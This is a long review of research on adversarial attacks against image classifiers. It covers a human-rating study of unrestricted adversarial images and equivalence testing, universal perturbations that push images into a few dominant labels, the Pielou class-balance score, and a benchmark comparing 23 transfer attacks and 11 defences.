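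Fazlija and colleagues object that such studies usually left out power analyses, effect sizes and checks that raters were paying attention, all of which readers need in order to trust the results. A power analysis calculates in advance how many raters a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. An effect size shows how large a difference is, not only whether one exists. Many papers on unrestricted attacks had no raters at all. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), an early outline of the project, says that none of the existing human studies offered statistically significant insights.

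### A definition with three conditions

Fazlija and colleagues start with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. An attack method turns x into x′ without any Lp limit on the pixels. The result is an unrestricted adversarial image if:

- people would most often give x′ the same label as x;
- the classifier gives x′ a different label;
- the mean human rating of how modified x′ looks differs from the mean rating of real images by at most a tolerance Δ, which the study sets at 0.2 on a five-point scale.

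Under the starting conditions, an attack method gets no credit for an image that the classifier already mislabelled, or for changing the label from one object in a photograph to another that is also there. The definition excludes images generated from scratch, because they have no original x.

The third condition compares adversarial images with the collection they came from rather than with an ideal of photographic quality. ImageNet contains many old, poorly lit photographs, so an adversarial image can look just as poor and still meet the condition.

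In practice, the study tests this condition on averages over many images, so an attack method can pass despite a few obvious failures. Suppose real images average 0.92 and 95% of a method's images look exactly as real, but everyone gives the other 5% the lowest score, −2. The average falls by 0.05 × 2.92, or about 0.15, and the method still passes.

### How people rated the images

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Participants had to report fluent English and normal colour vision, and pass a short test with digits hidden in coloured dots. They also had to pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited those images by hand in a photo editor to avoid training people on the traces of one attack method.

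Each participant then rated 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("Definitely Modified") to +2 ("Definitely Real"). Fifty were real photographs, fifty were adversarial images from a single attack method, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more checks was excluded.

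These filters removed many people. In the first experiment, 74 of 128 invited participants remained. Some had failed the colour test by never choosing "I don't see a digit", which suggests carelessness more than colour blindness. The recruitment figures for some later experiments don't add up. For one, the paper lists 85 people invited and 56 lost, but 50 remaining.

The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet images that the researchers selected by hand. Each shows one object and has no obvious edits such as watermarks, and the target model labels it correctly with high confidence. The target model was a ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, adversarially trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The 346 participants gave 17,300 ratings to real images and 17,300 to adversarial ones.

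### Why a missing difference proves nothing

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if two averages were equal. A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. Suppose real images score 0.5 points higher than adversarial ones, with a standard error (the typical sampling error of that figure) of 0.4. This gap isn't statistically significant, but the true gap could still be above 1. An attacker could therefore claim that an attack is imperceptible just by recruiting very few raters.

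Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is too large until the data show otherwise. Let d be the mean rating of real images minus that of adversarial images, and s the standard error of d. The test computes

t₁ = (d + 0.2) ÷ s and t₂ = (0.2 − d) ÷ s.

Both t₁ and t₂ must exceed a critical value of about 1.7. A large t₁ rules out adversarial images looking more real than photographs by over 0.2, and a large t₂ rules out their looking less real by over 0.2. With a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05, t₁ is 5 and t₂ is 3, so the attack method passes. With a gap of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.4, t₂ is −0.75, so the method fails. Because each person saw a different random selection of images, Fazlija and colleagues estimate d with a model that allows for differences between raters and between images.

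The tolerance of 0.2 has a weaker basis than the test itself. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real images varied. In the widest case, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. So the tolerance reflects variation between groups of raters rather than the smallest change that people care about. Each experiment also had only 61 to 74 participants, so the groups overlapped heavily and varied less than groups of new participants would. None of this affects the verdicts, because every gap was far larger than 0.2.

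### None of the six was imperceptible

Three of the attack methods change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours common for that kind of object. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models.

| Attack method | Success rate | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real | Gap |
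|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap, AdvPP's, is more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues report that all six attack methods failed the equivalence test and treat this as evidence that the attacks' changes are visible. Their conclusion is right, although a failed equivalence test doesn't by itself show a difference, just as a failed significance test doesn't show equality. The p-values for t₂ all round to 1.000, so a test of the opposite claim, that the gap exceeds 0.2, would have succeeded easily.

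The real photographs came from the same set each time, but their average rating fell from 1.03 when shown with NCF's images to 0.59 when shown with AdvPP's. Raters who had to look for subtle changes became suspicious of ordinary photographs too, and they spent about 8 seconds on each image instead of 6. The gap between real and adversarial ratings is therefore a better measure than the adversarial rating alone. ACA is slightly ahead of SemanticAdv by this measure, though its adversarial images were rated lower.

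The researchers had expected newer and more complex attack methods to look better. The diffusion attacks did somewhat better as a group, but SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. The attacks damaged images in different ways. NCF often gave whole pictures garish colours, AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds, and ACA produced essentially new pictures with a simplified main object.

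Attack methods that succeeded more often tended to be more visible. The rank correlation between success rate and the size of the gap is +0.71, though six methods are too few to establish a trend. The paper concludes that success does not correlate with imperceptibility, but its figures weakly suggest a trade-off between them. The comparison also favours methods that rarely succeed, because people rated only successful images. AdvPP supplied about 241 images and NCF about 2,735. AdvPP may have succeeded mainly on photographs that needed little change, and the study did not compare the two methods on photographs where both succeeded.

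A seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, which makes images on several surrogate models and looks for the smallest change that transfers. The attack fooled the target model on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs. Its gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's, and it also failed the equivalence test. It would almost certainly have failed whatever the gap, because the two reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21, and with that error even a gap of zero gives t₁ and t₂ of only 0.95. The images were still visibly altered, since a gap of 1.01 is nearly four standard errors above the tolerance.

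### Automated scores in nearly the reverse order

Fazlija and colleagues computed eight automated scores for the same six attack methods. One was a Fréchet distance that applies the FID formula to features from DINOv2, a newer network than Inception. Another was TOPIQ, which compares each image with its original. The table also includes ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text.

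| Attack method | Gap in human ratings | Images, about | Fréchet distance | TOPIQ (higher is better) | GPT-4o mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.359 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.278 | −0.63 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 422 | 1,329 | 0.458 | −0.91 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 1,341 | 696 | 0.391 | −1.51 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 914 | 548 | 0.299 | −1.41 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.346 | −1.50 |

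NCF, whose images people found easiest to spot, has the best Fréchet distance score, and AdvPP has the worst. The Fréchet ranking has a correlation of −0.94 with the human ranking. When the researchers combined all eight scores, NCF again came first by a wide margin.

The number of images probably explains much of the scores' apparent failure here. The Fréchet distance is biased upwards when a set is small, and these sets differ in size by a factor of eleven. NCF had the most images and the lowest distance, while AdvPP had the fewest and the highest. A set of 241 images also can't match the variety of 2,966 real photographs from nearly a thousand classes. A fairer comparison would have used equal numbers of images made from the same originals. The paper doesn't discuss this.

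TOPIQ doesn't have this problem because it scores images one by one. Fazlija and colleagues consider its ranking closer to the human data, but its correlation with the ranking by gap is only +0.09. They also compared 15 such scores, including SSIM and LPIPS, with the ratings of individual images. TOPIQ did best overall, with correlations ranging from 0.46 for SemanticAdv to −0.06 for cAdv.

Noise in the ratings may explain some of the low correlations. Each participant rated a random selection of images, and NCF's images received fewer than two ratings each on average, too few to judge any single image reliably. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10.

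Most of the scores Chen and colleagues reported favoured DiffAttack over ACA, but SCOOTER's raters found ACA's images harder to spot. The two studies used different photographs and target models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. SSIM and LPIPS also penalise ACA for departing from the original image, which the raters didn't have for comparison.

### GPT-4o as a first screen

A full SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack method. Having GPT-4o rate 2,966 images would cost about $4.90. The researchers adapted the participants' instructions into a prompt and asked the model to rate one image at a time, from −2 to +2.

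GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively. It rated between 89% and 95% of the images from SemanticAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack negatively, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues wrote in the July 2025 version that it "only consistently detects" four of the six attacks. In the revised version, they present the same four as evidence that GPT-4o can serve as a preliminary screen. On the project's website, they call human evaluation "still essential".

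GPT-4o was better at comparing attack methods than these percentages suggest. Its ranking correlates at +0.83 with the human ranking, and the same three methods are in the top three of both. Its average rating of real photographs was 1.81, so its gap for AdvPP was 1.31, far above the 0.2 threshold. Although GPT-4o failed to detect most of AdvPP's images, a researcher who applied SCOOTER's criterion to its average ratings would have rejected all six attack methods. A researcher relying on those ratings could still accept another attack method if only people notice its changes.

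Newer models have improved at the related task of detecting AI-made portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on real portrait photographs and AI-made versions of them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8% accuracy, with real and AI-made portraits weighted equally, while adults in their twenties had reached 88.5%. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI-made portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real ones as AI.

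Other models had much stronger biases. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 86.9% of all the pictures "AI", so it would reject almost any attack method if used for screening. Llama 4 Maverick identified only 9.1% of the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and would let most through. Across the 19 models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs with different labelled examples. A screening study therefore needs multiple runs and real photographs as a baseline. The portraits were complete AI recreations, so the results don't show whether these models would detect a slightly deformed background in an otherwise genuine photograph.

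A model can rank images much as people do and still use the rating scale differently. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared four models with 2,501 people who rated the attractiveness of faces. The models' rankings matched those of individual people at least as well as people's rankings matched each other, but the models gave higher ratings overall. GPT-4o's ratings of adversarial images show a similar pattern. This makes it risky to average human and model ratings, as *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) does for 60 altered image-text pairs. Its scores combine ratings from three human experts with those from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a reader can't tell whether the human and model ratings were similar.

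### What the ratings cover

SCOOTER's raters were primed to look for edits. The study's title was a question about how well they could detect modified images, the instructions described odd colours and sharp edges as signs of editing, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Half of the ordinary test images were altered. Someone scrolling through photographs would notice far less, so a gap of 1.11 doesn't mean that AdvPP's images would attract attention in everyday use. The strict task suits a claim of imperceptibility, but many attackers would only need to fool less attentive viewers.

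All the photographs came from ImageNet, and all the main attacks were on one adversarially trained model. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that such a model probably forces attack methods to make larger changes. The same methods might produce more natural-looking images against an undefended model. The correlations between how natural images looked and how many of four other models they fooled were all weak, between −0.16 and +0.08. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 29, but no age group's ratings contradicted the main result.

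Later studies used other tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a machine-learning background an adversarial image beside its clean original. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for the paper's own attack method and 94.5% for an older method. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each image for two seconds and rated its artifacts from 1 to 5. They all used the same monitor in one room, which removes the differences between screens that affect online studies.

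Attacks with an L-infinity limit seem harder to spot than the six in SCOOTER. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers identified altered faces with 60.8% accuracy at a limit of 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255. The chance-level result suggests that the smaller changes are visually indistinguishable in practice, as the paper concludes, but establishing this would require an equivalence test.

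*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people flagged 42% of its adversarial images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. They also mistook more of the clean images for altered ones at the lower budget. In a second test, ten people picked the 20 most altered of 40 images from four attack methods. They believed that half of the images were clean, but all 40 were adversarial. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These shares must average 50% because participants had to pick half of the images, so they rank the methods but don't measure how visible each attack is.

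An image can also look edited and still keep its meaning. A bright red lizard is obviously edited but still a lizard, so a classifier that labels it as something else is wrong. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested separately whether adversarial images made with an image generator kept their correct label and whether they looked real. The majority vote of crowd workers matched the correct label for 99.2% of the adversarial images. In a second test, workers judged 74.3% of one kind of adversarial image and 70.8% of another to be real, compared with 74.7% of generated images without an attack.

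SCOOTER measured only whether images looked modified. Its participants never named the object in a picture, so the study didn't test the first condition of its own definition. In 2018, Sharif and colleagues had asked people only for labels. The lack of human labels in SCOOTER matters most for ACA, whose pictures only vaguely resemble their originals. If ACA turns a photograph of one breed of dog into a convincing picture of another, the classifier's new label may be correct, and the image would then count as a success even though the classifier made no error.

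## Attacks that push images into a few classes

How natural adversarial images look is separate from which wrong labels they receive. Some attack methods spread the classifier's errors over hundreds of classes, while others make it label almost every photograph "harp" or "brain coral".

### One pattern for every image

Most attack methods compute a separate change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern to add to any photograph. Their procedure goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the procedure finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and brings the result back within the size limit for perturbations. It stops once the pattern changes enough labels.

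"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compute, for each network, a single pattern that could be added to any image, with an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other photographs. For one network, GoogLeNet, the paper includes a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group nearly all the arrows pointed to the same label, which the paper calls dominant. The attack did not aim for these dominant labels, because its procedure accepts any change of label.

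Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so pushing images in one direction often moves them into one of these regions. To study why one pattern works on so many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed each image's label. These perturbations mostly lay in a small number of shared directions. A random pattern built from 100 such directions fooled a network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an entirely random pattern of the same L2 size. The shared directions explain how one pattern can push many images out of their classes, but not why the images end up in the same few classes.

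Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured dominance directly, as the share of altered images that receive the one, three or five most common labels. These are their results for six of nine networks:

| Network | Labels changed | Top label | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
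| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |

The attack succeeds about equally often on AlexNet and VGG16, but the most common label accounts for 35% of the images on AlexNet and 93% on VGG16. The Pielou score would clearly distinguish the two cases, because these shares imply a score between about 0.34 and 0.60 on AlexNet and at most 0.09 on VGG16.

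On all nine networks, the most common label was the one the network gives to the pattern without a photograph. For GoogLeNet, VGG16 and VGG19, that label was brain coral. The photograph apparently contributes very little to the label once the pattern is added.

Ye and colleagues explain this by neural collapse, the tendency of a network's last-layer features to cluster tightly around the average for each class late in training. If all the images of a class have nearly the same features, a pattern that makes the network misclassify a few of them should work on the rest. In support, they recomputed the patterns from one photograph per class instead of fifty, and the success rate fell by less than one percentage point on each of six networks. But neural collapse concerns variation within a class, so it doesn't explain why the networks would label images from a thousand classes as brain coral.

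Their targeted attacks on VGG16 give some support to the older idea that certain labels are easier to reach. When they aimed the pattern at each of ten randomly chosen classes, VGG16 gave the intended label to between 73% and 84% of images, depending on the class. When they aimed it at brain coral, the figure was 94%. An older attack method showed a wider gap, with 24% to 82% for the random classes and 91% for brain coral.

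*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) measures how a universal pattern affects a network by computing an entropy for each layer, where a lower value means a more certain classification at that point. Adding the pattern lowered the entropy considerably. The paper interprets this as the pattern's features overwhelming those of the photograph, so that the network reaches a label at an earlier layer. The patterns in that experiment were targeted, meaning the researchers chose the label in advance. The result is consistent with what Ye and colleagues saw when they fed in the pattern alone, but it doesn't explain why an untargeted attack pushes images into one class rather than another.

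### Recognising an attack method by its wrong labels

Universal patterns are an extreme case because every image gets the same change. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted the wrong labels produced by PGD and 23 attacks designed to fool models other than the surrogate. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, about five per class.

Two groups of attack methods spread their errors fairly evenly across classes. One group stabilizes the gradient using information from earlier steps, and the other computes it on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image. Errors were more concentrated for methods that disrupt the network's internal features or modify the surrogate model, and most concentrated for those that train a separate network to produce the change in one pass. One of these, CDA, made the classifier label almost every image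 a harp. Such networks tend to output much the same pattern for every image, so their outputs are close to universal perturbations. Zhao and colleagues leave the reason for this to future work.

They also noticed that the most frequent labels tend to be richly textured things, such as brain coral and jigsaw puzzles, and took this as a sign that the changes consist of fine detail. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks with the most concentrated labels are those that use trained networks, such as CDA, and elsewhere they describe the changes these networks make as coarse.

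Zhao and colleagues tested how distinctive the labels are by trying to identify the attack method from the target model's output. They altered 500 photographs with each of the 24 attack methods, trained a classifier on 400 images per method and tested it on the other 100. Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time. The classifier was right 14.6% of the time given only the top label and 18.5% given the top five. Adding more labels made it slightly less accurate. A network given the altered images was right 60.4% of the time, so the labels contain much less information about the attack method than the images do.

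The labels may be more informative than 18.5% suggests. Zhao and colleagues used the class numbers as input. If they entered them as plain quantities, the classifier would have treated class 109 as similar to class 110 and unlike class 900, whatever those classes contain. However, they also claim that the five attack methods that train a network are very easy to trace from the top label alone, which can't be true of all five. Identifying five of the 24 attack methods every time would give an accuracy of at least 20.8%, but they measured 14.6%. One of the five, TTP, aims at ten classes by design, so its top label would vary.

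### Who needs balanced errors

A tester wants to find many different weaknesses. If a network classifies ten thousand altered photographs as harps, the tester learns that something in the network responds too strongly to one pattern, but the ten-thousandth photograph adds very little to the first hundred. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) object, as Pei and colleagues did, to counting errors separately when they share a cause. They point out that testers of ordinary software count distinct faults rather than failed runs.

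An attacker usually doesn't care whether the misclassified images are spread across many classes. A universal pattern is convenient because adding it to a new photograph takes almost no computation, even if every photograph ends up in the same class. A targeted attacker wants them all in one class. Concentrated errors risk detection, though, since the operator of an image service would probably notice if half its uploads were suddenly classified as harps.

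Class balance was previously called output impartiality, a name that can suggest it measures whether a classifier treats people fairly. Harel-Canada and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from fairness. The Pielou score describes a set of test images by how evenly the classifier's predictions for them are spread across classes, so the same classifier gets different scores with different test sets.

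### How the Pielou score depends on the test set

The score can stay high even if one class takes half of the outputs, as the earlier calculation gave 0.78 for ten classes. With more classes, it also depends heavily on the number of images. A hundred images can receive at most 100 different labels, so on ImageNet's 1,000 classes the score can't exceed

log 100 ÷ log 1,000 = 0.67.

Even 1,000 images are too few for a score near 1. If a classifier picked labels at random from 1,000 classes, the score would average about 0.66 for 100 images, 0.92 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 5,000, so the scores of two attack methods are comparable only if they come from equal numbers of images. Scores for datasets with different numbers of classes aren't comparable without conversion, because 0.5 corresponds to an even spread over about three classes out of 10, but about 32 out of 1,000.

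Small sets also give erratic results. *NPC* (2022) proposes two coverage criteria and compares them with class balance on sets of 100 and 500 images. In some of the smaller sets, most images received the same label. With 100 images, coverage and class balance were negatively correlated on some models, but with 500 the correlation was strong and positive on every model.

A more serious problem is deciding whether to count failed attacks. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of ten digits, and an attack turns 30% of the other digits into 8s but never succeeds on an 8. If only the successes count, every label is an 8 and the score is 0. If all images count, 37% are labelled 8 and each of the other digits keeps 7%, which gives a score of 0.89. Counting all images would also give a score of 1 to an attack that did nothing, on a classifier that labels every clean image correctly.

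Harel-Canada and colleagues apparently counted every image, since they describe each set as completely impartial before the attack. Their attacks failed more often the more weight they gave to raising coverage. More failures mean more images that keep their original, evenly spread labels, so class balance would have risen even if the successful attacks were as lopsided as before. This may partly explain why most of their correlations between coverage and class balance were positive.

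In the AIGENT comparison, Khan and colleagues probably counted only the images that fooled the network. DeepXplore fooled their MNIST network on 45.7% of digits and had a Pielou score of 0.47. If all images were counted and each digit were equally common, no attack method with that success rate could score below 0.60. The scores in the two papers therefore seem to measure different things.

Leaving out the failures creates a different problem, because the successes may come mostly from a few classes even when every class starts with the same number of images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average success rate of 46% on an ImageNet network, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, found that birds and cats were easier to attack than frogs and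 trucks on several CIFAR-10 networks, though they used only 100 images in total.

The mix of original images alone can determine the score. If an attack turns every digit into the next one up, and 9 into 0, a set with equal numbers of all ten digits scores 1, while a set of only 4s scores 0.

### Two confusion tables with the same score

Because the Pielou score uses only the totals for each label, it ignores which true class each image came from. Suppose that a classifier has four classes and that two attack methods both succeed on all 360 originals, 90 per class. The rows give the true class and the columns the label after the attack. The first attack method swaps similar classes:

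| True class | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The second spreads each class evenly over the other three:

| True class | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Dog | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Ship | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Truck | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

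Every column adds up to 90 in both tables, so both attack methods have a perfect Pielou score of 1. But the first method produces only four of the twelve possible kinds of error, while the second produces all of them.

A score for each true class would separate them. For the images of class i that fool the classifier, let qᵢⱼ be the share that receives the wrong label j. The score for class i is then

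Jᵢ = −(sum over j of qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ) ÷ log(K − 1),

with K − 1 instead of K because the correct label is no longer possible. It is 0 for every class in the first table and 1 for every class in the second.

The per-class score needs many images per class. With five originals per class, as in the data of Zhao and colleagues, it can't exceed log 5 ÷ log 999, or 0.23, on ImageNet. Counting distinct error pairs, such as "cat labelled as dog", is simpler and gives 4 and 12 for the two tables. But the count rises with the number of images, and a pair that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs ninety times. ImageNet also has 999,000 possible pairs, so 5,000 images can cover at most about half a percent of them.

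Neither alternative takes into account which errors are plausible. A classifier is more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a ship, but an attack that turned every cat into a ship and every dog into a truck, and the reverse, would get the same results as the first table. Even a universal pattern can preserve some of the tendency to confuse similar classes. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a study of a smaller photograph collection, also found dominant labels, but most of the strong links were between labels in the same category, such as cat and dog.

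So a perfectly even spread across classes isn't necessarily best for testing. A tester who wants to know which mistakes users will encounter could compare the attack's confusion table with the classifier's errors on unaltered images, and would prefer the first attack method. The second would probably suit a tester looking for unexpected faults.

### Counting faults instead of labels

Aghababaeyan and colleagues go further and try to estimate the number of distinct faults. They take the images that a network mislabels and describe each one by 512 features from a separate network, its true label and its wrong label. They then compress these descriptions to fewer dimensions, cluster them, and count each cluster as one fault. Across six network-dataset pairs, they find between 85 and 187 clusters.

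All four datasets have ten classes, so only 90 error pairs are possible. Five of the six networks had more than 90 clusters, with the highest number on CIFAR-10. If the clusters are real, a single pair such as "cat labelled as dog" can cover several different faults, which no measure based on labels alone could separate.

Their images were ordinary photographs and digits, and the method may not work as well on adversarial images. An attack can also alter the features that the network extracts to describe the images, as happens with FID. Clusters might then reflect the attack's typical pattern more than the causes of the errors.

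Research on test generation still uses the simpler measure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites two studies of how coverage relates to output impartiality. It suggests that coverage criteria sensitive to output impartiality could guide programs towards more diverse tests. The formula printed in the survey is missing its minus sign, as is the one in the AIGENT paper.

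A program can also achieve balance easily by aiming for it directly. *Black Boxes, White Noise* (2023) describes BRINC, which produces balanced inputs for comparing two networks. At each step, it picks an input with the label that is currently rarest and alters it slightly to try to produce another input with that label. It starts with one blank input and one of random noise, so its inputs don't have to look like anything recognizable. A set of these inputs could have a Pielou score near 1 even if a person couldn't label any of them.

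## Twenty-three transfer attacks under one L-infinity budget, and the case for comparing whole curves

Two attack methods with the same L-infinity limit can change an image by very different total amounts, because the limit doesn't restrict how many pixel values change. Transfer studies still tend to fix the limit, usually at 16 of the 255 brightness steps, and compare only success rates.

### How fully an attack method uses its budget

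Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured how much of the allowed change attack methods use. Because L2 distance grows with image size, they report it as a root mean square error (RMSE), the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Under an L-infinity limit of 16, the RMSE reaches its maximum of 16 only if every pixel value changes by the full amount.

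| Attack method | RMSE | Increase over PGD | Equivalent share of values at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 | – | 19% |
| PGD with momentum (MI, NI) | about 12 | about 70% | 56% |
| FGSM | about 16 | about 130% | 100% |

The last column is (RMSE ÷ 16)², the share of values that would have to be at the limit, with all the others unchanged, to produce that RMSE.

Chen and colleagues say PGD uses so little of its budget because the gradient is large for a few pixels and tiny for most. In the common version of PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, reversals in that sign between steps probably matter more. Suppose each step moves a pixel by 2, and the gradient points up in seven steps and down in three. The pixel ends only 8 from where it started, half the limit of 16. Momentum adds the gradients of earlier steps to the current one, so a brief reversal no longer turns the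 pixel around. FGSM takes a single step of 16, so it has no reversals. This may explain why FGSM often transfers better than PGD, although PGD is much stronger against the surrogate model.

The researchers compared seven ways of updating the image, using four surrogate models and nine target models. They stopped every run at the same loss on the surrogate so that no method could transfer better just by attacking the surrogate harder. Methods with a larger RMSE generally transferred better, and adding a term that rewarded a larger L2 distance improved transfer in every case. When the researchers instead stopped each run at an RMSE of 15, almost all the methods transferred about equally well.

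The last result is less general than it looks. At an RMSE of 15, the methods' perturbations could differ only slightly in size, since that RMSE is equivalent to changing 88% of the values by the maximum allowed and leaving the rest unchanged. The seven methods also differed only in how they turned gradients into steps. Many transfer attacks transform the input image or modify the surrogate model, but none of these seven did.

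### Equal settings within each family

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of transfer attacks, sorting 23 methods into five families. Four families each change one part of PGD, and the fifth replaces PGD.

| Family | What it does | Attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilisation | Adds gradients from earlier steps | MI, NI, PI |
| Input augmentation | Computes gradients on transformed copies of the image | DI, TI, SI, VT, Admix |
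| Feature disruption | Changes features in the middle of the network | TAP, AA, ILA, FIA, NAA |
| Surrogate refinement | Retrains or modifies the surrogate model | SGM, LinBP, RFA, IAA, DSM |
| Generative modelling | Trains a second network to output the change | GAP, CDA, GAPF, BIA, TTP |

Many of the original papers did not compare their method with the most similar ones, or did so under unequal settings. Others tested their method only in combination with other methods. For example, the Admix paper compared Admix plus SI with SI alone, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the study.

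Comparing attacks under equal settings reversed some published rankings. DI, one of the two oldest input augmentation methods, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. VT, a later method, adds random noise and averages the gradients over several noisy copies. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies had a transfer rate of 68.62%, compared with 65.38% for DI with its usual single copy. When DI also used 20 copies, its rate rose to 76.46%, which showed that VT's apparent lead had come from the extra copies.

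Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of its copies, which they measure by how much the transformation changes the network's output for its top class. The change is largest for DI, at 0.23, compared with 0.0017 for TI, 0.00039 for SI and 0.000091 for VT. Admix lowers the output by 0.035. This explanation fits the best and worst methods but not the ones in between. VT changes the output less than SI, but it transferred better to all four undefended target models when ResNet-50 was the surrogate.

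The three gradient stabilisation methods reached their best transfer within about 10 iterations, and further iterations sometimes lowered it. The other three iterative families needed more. A comparison at 10 iterations therefore favours methods with momentum, while one at 100 may penalise them. For the main experiments, the researchers used 10 iterations for gradient stabilisation and 50 for the other iterative families. They recommend plotting transfer against the number of iterations.

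Another surprise is that a good surrogate evidently doesn't have to classify images accurately. IAA, a surrogate refinement attack, changes its surrogate so heavily that the surrogate labels only 34.9% of the photographs correctly, but IAA's images fooled the target model DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time.

### Eleven defences and the failure of DiffPure

The main experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a limit of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The researchers tested undefended networks and 11 defences, including three that preprocess the image and three that use a trained network to try to remove the adversarial change. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each target. ViT is a vision transformer, which has a different structure from the surrogate. PubDef is a model trained on adversarial images from 24 public models, and Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service.

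| Attack method | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | NRP | DiffPure | PubDef | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| PGD | 79.6 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 78.9 | 13.1 | 48.7 | 55 |
| PI | 92.1 | 66.0 | 33.3 | 93.3 | 20.4 | 73.1 | 59 |
| DI | 99.0 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 81.4 | 16.1 | 85.5 | 65 |
| FIA | 97.5 | 88.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 | 28.5 | 92.6 | 74 |
| RFA | 77.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.7 | 77 |
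| CDA | 99.2 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 3.9 | 62.0 | 98.1 | 86 |
| GAPF | 99.6 | 99.2 | 72.5 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 99.3 | 94 |

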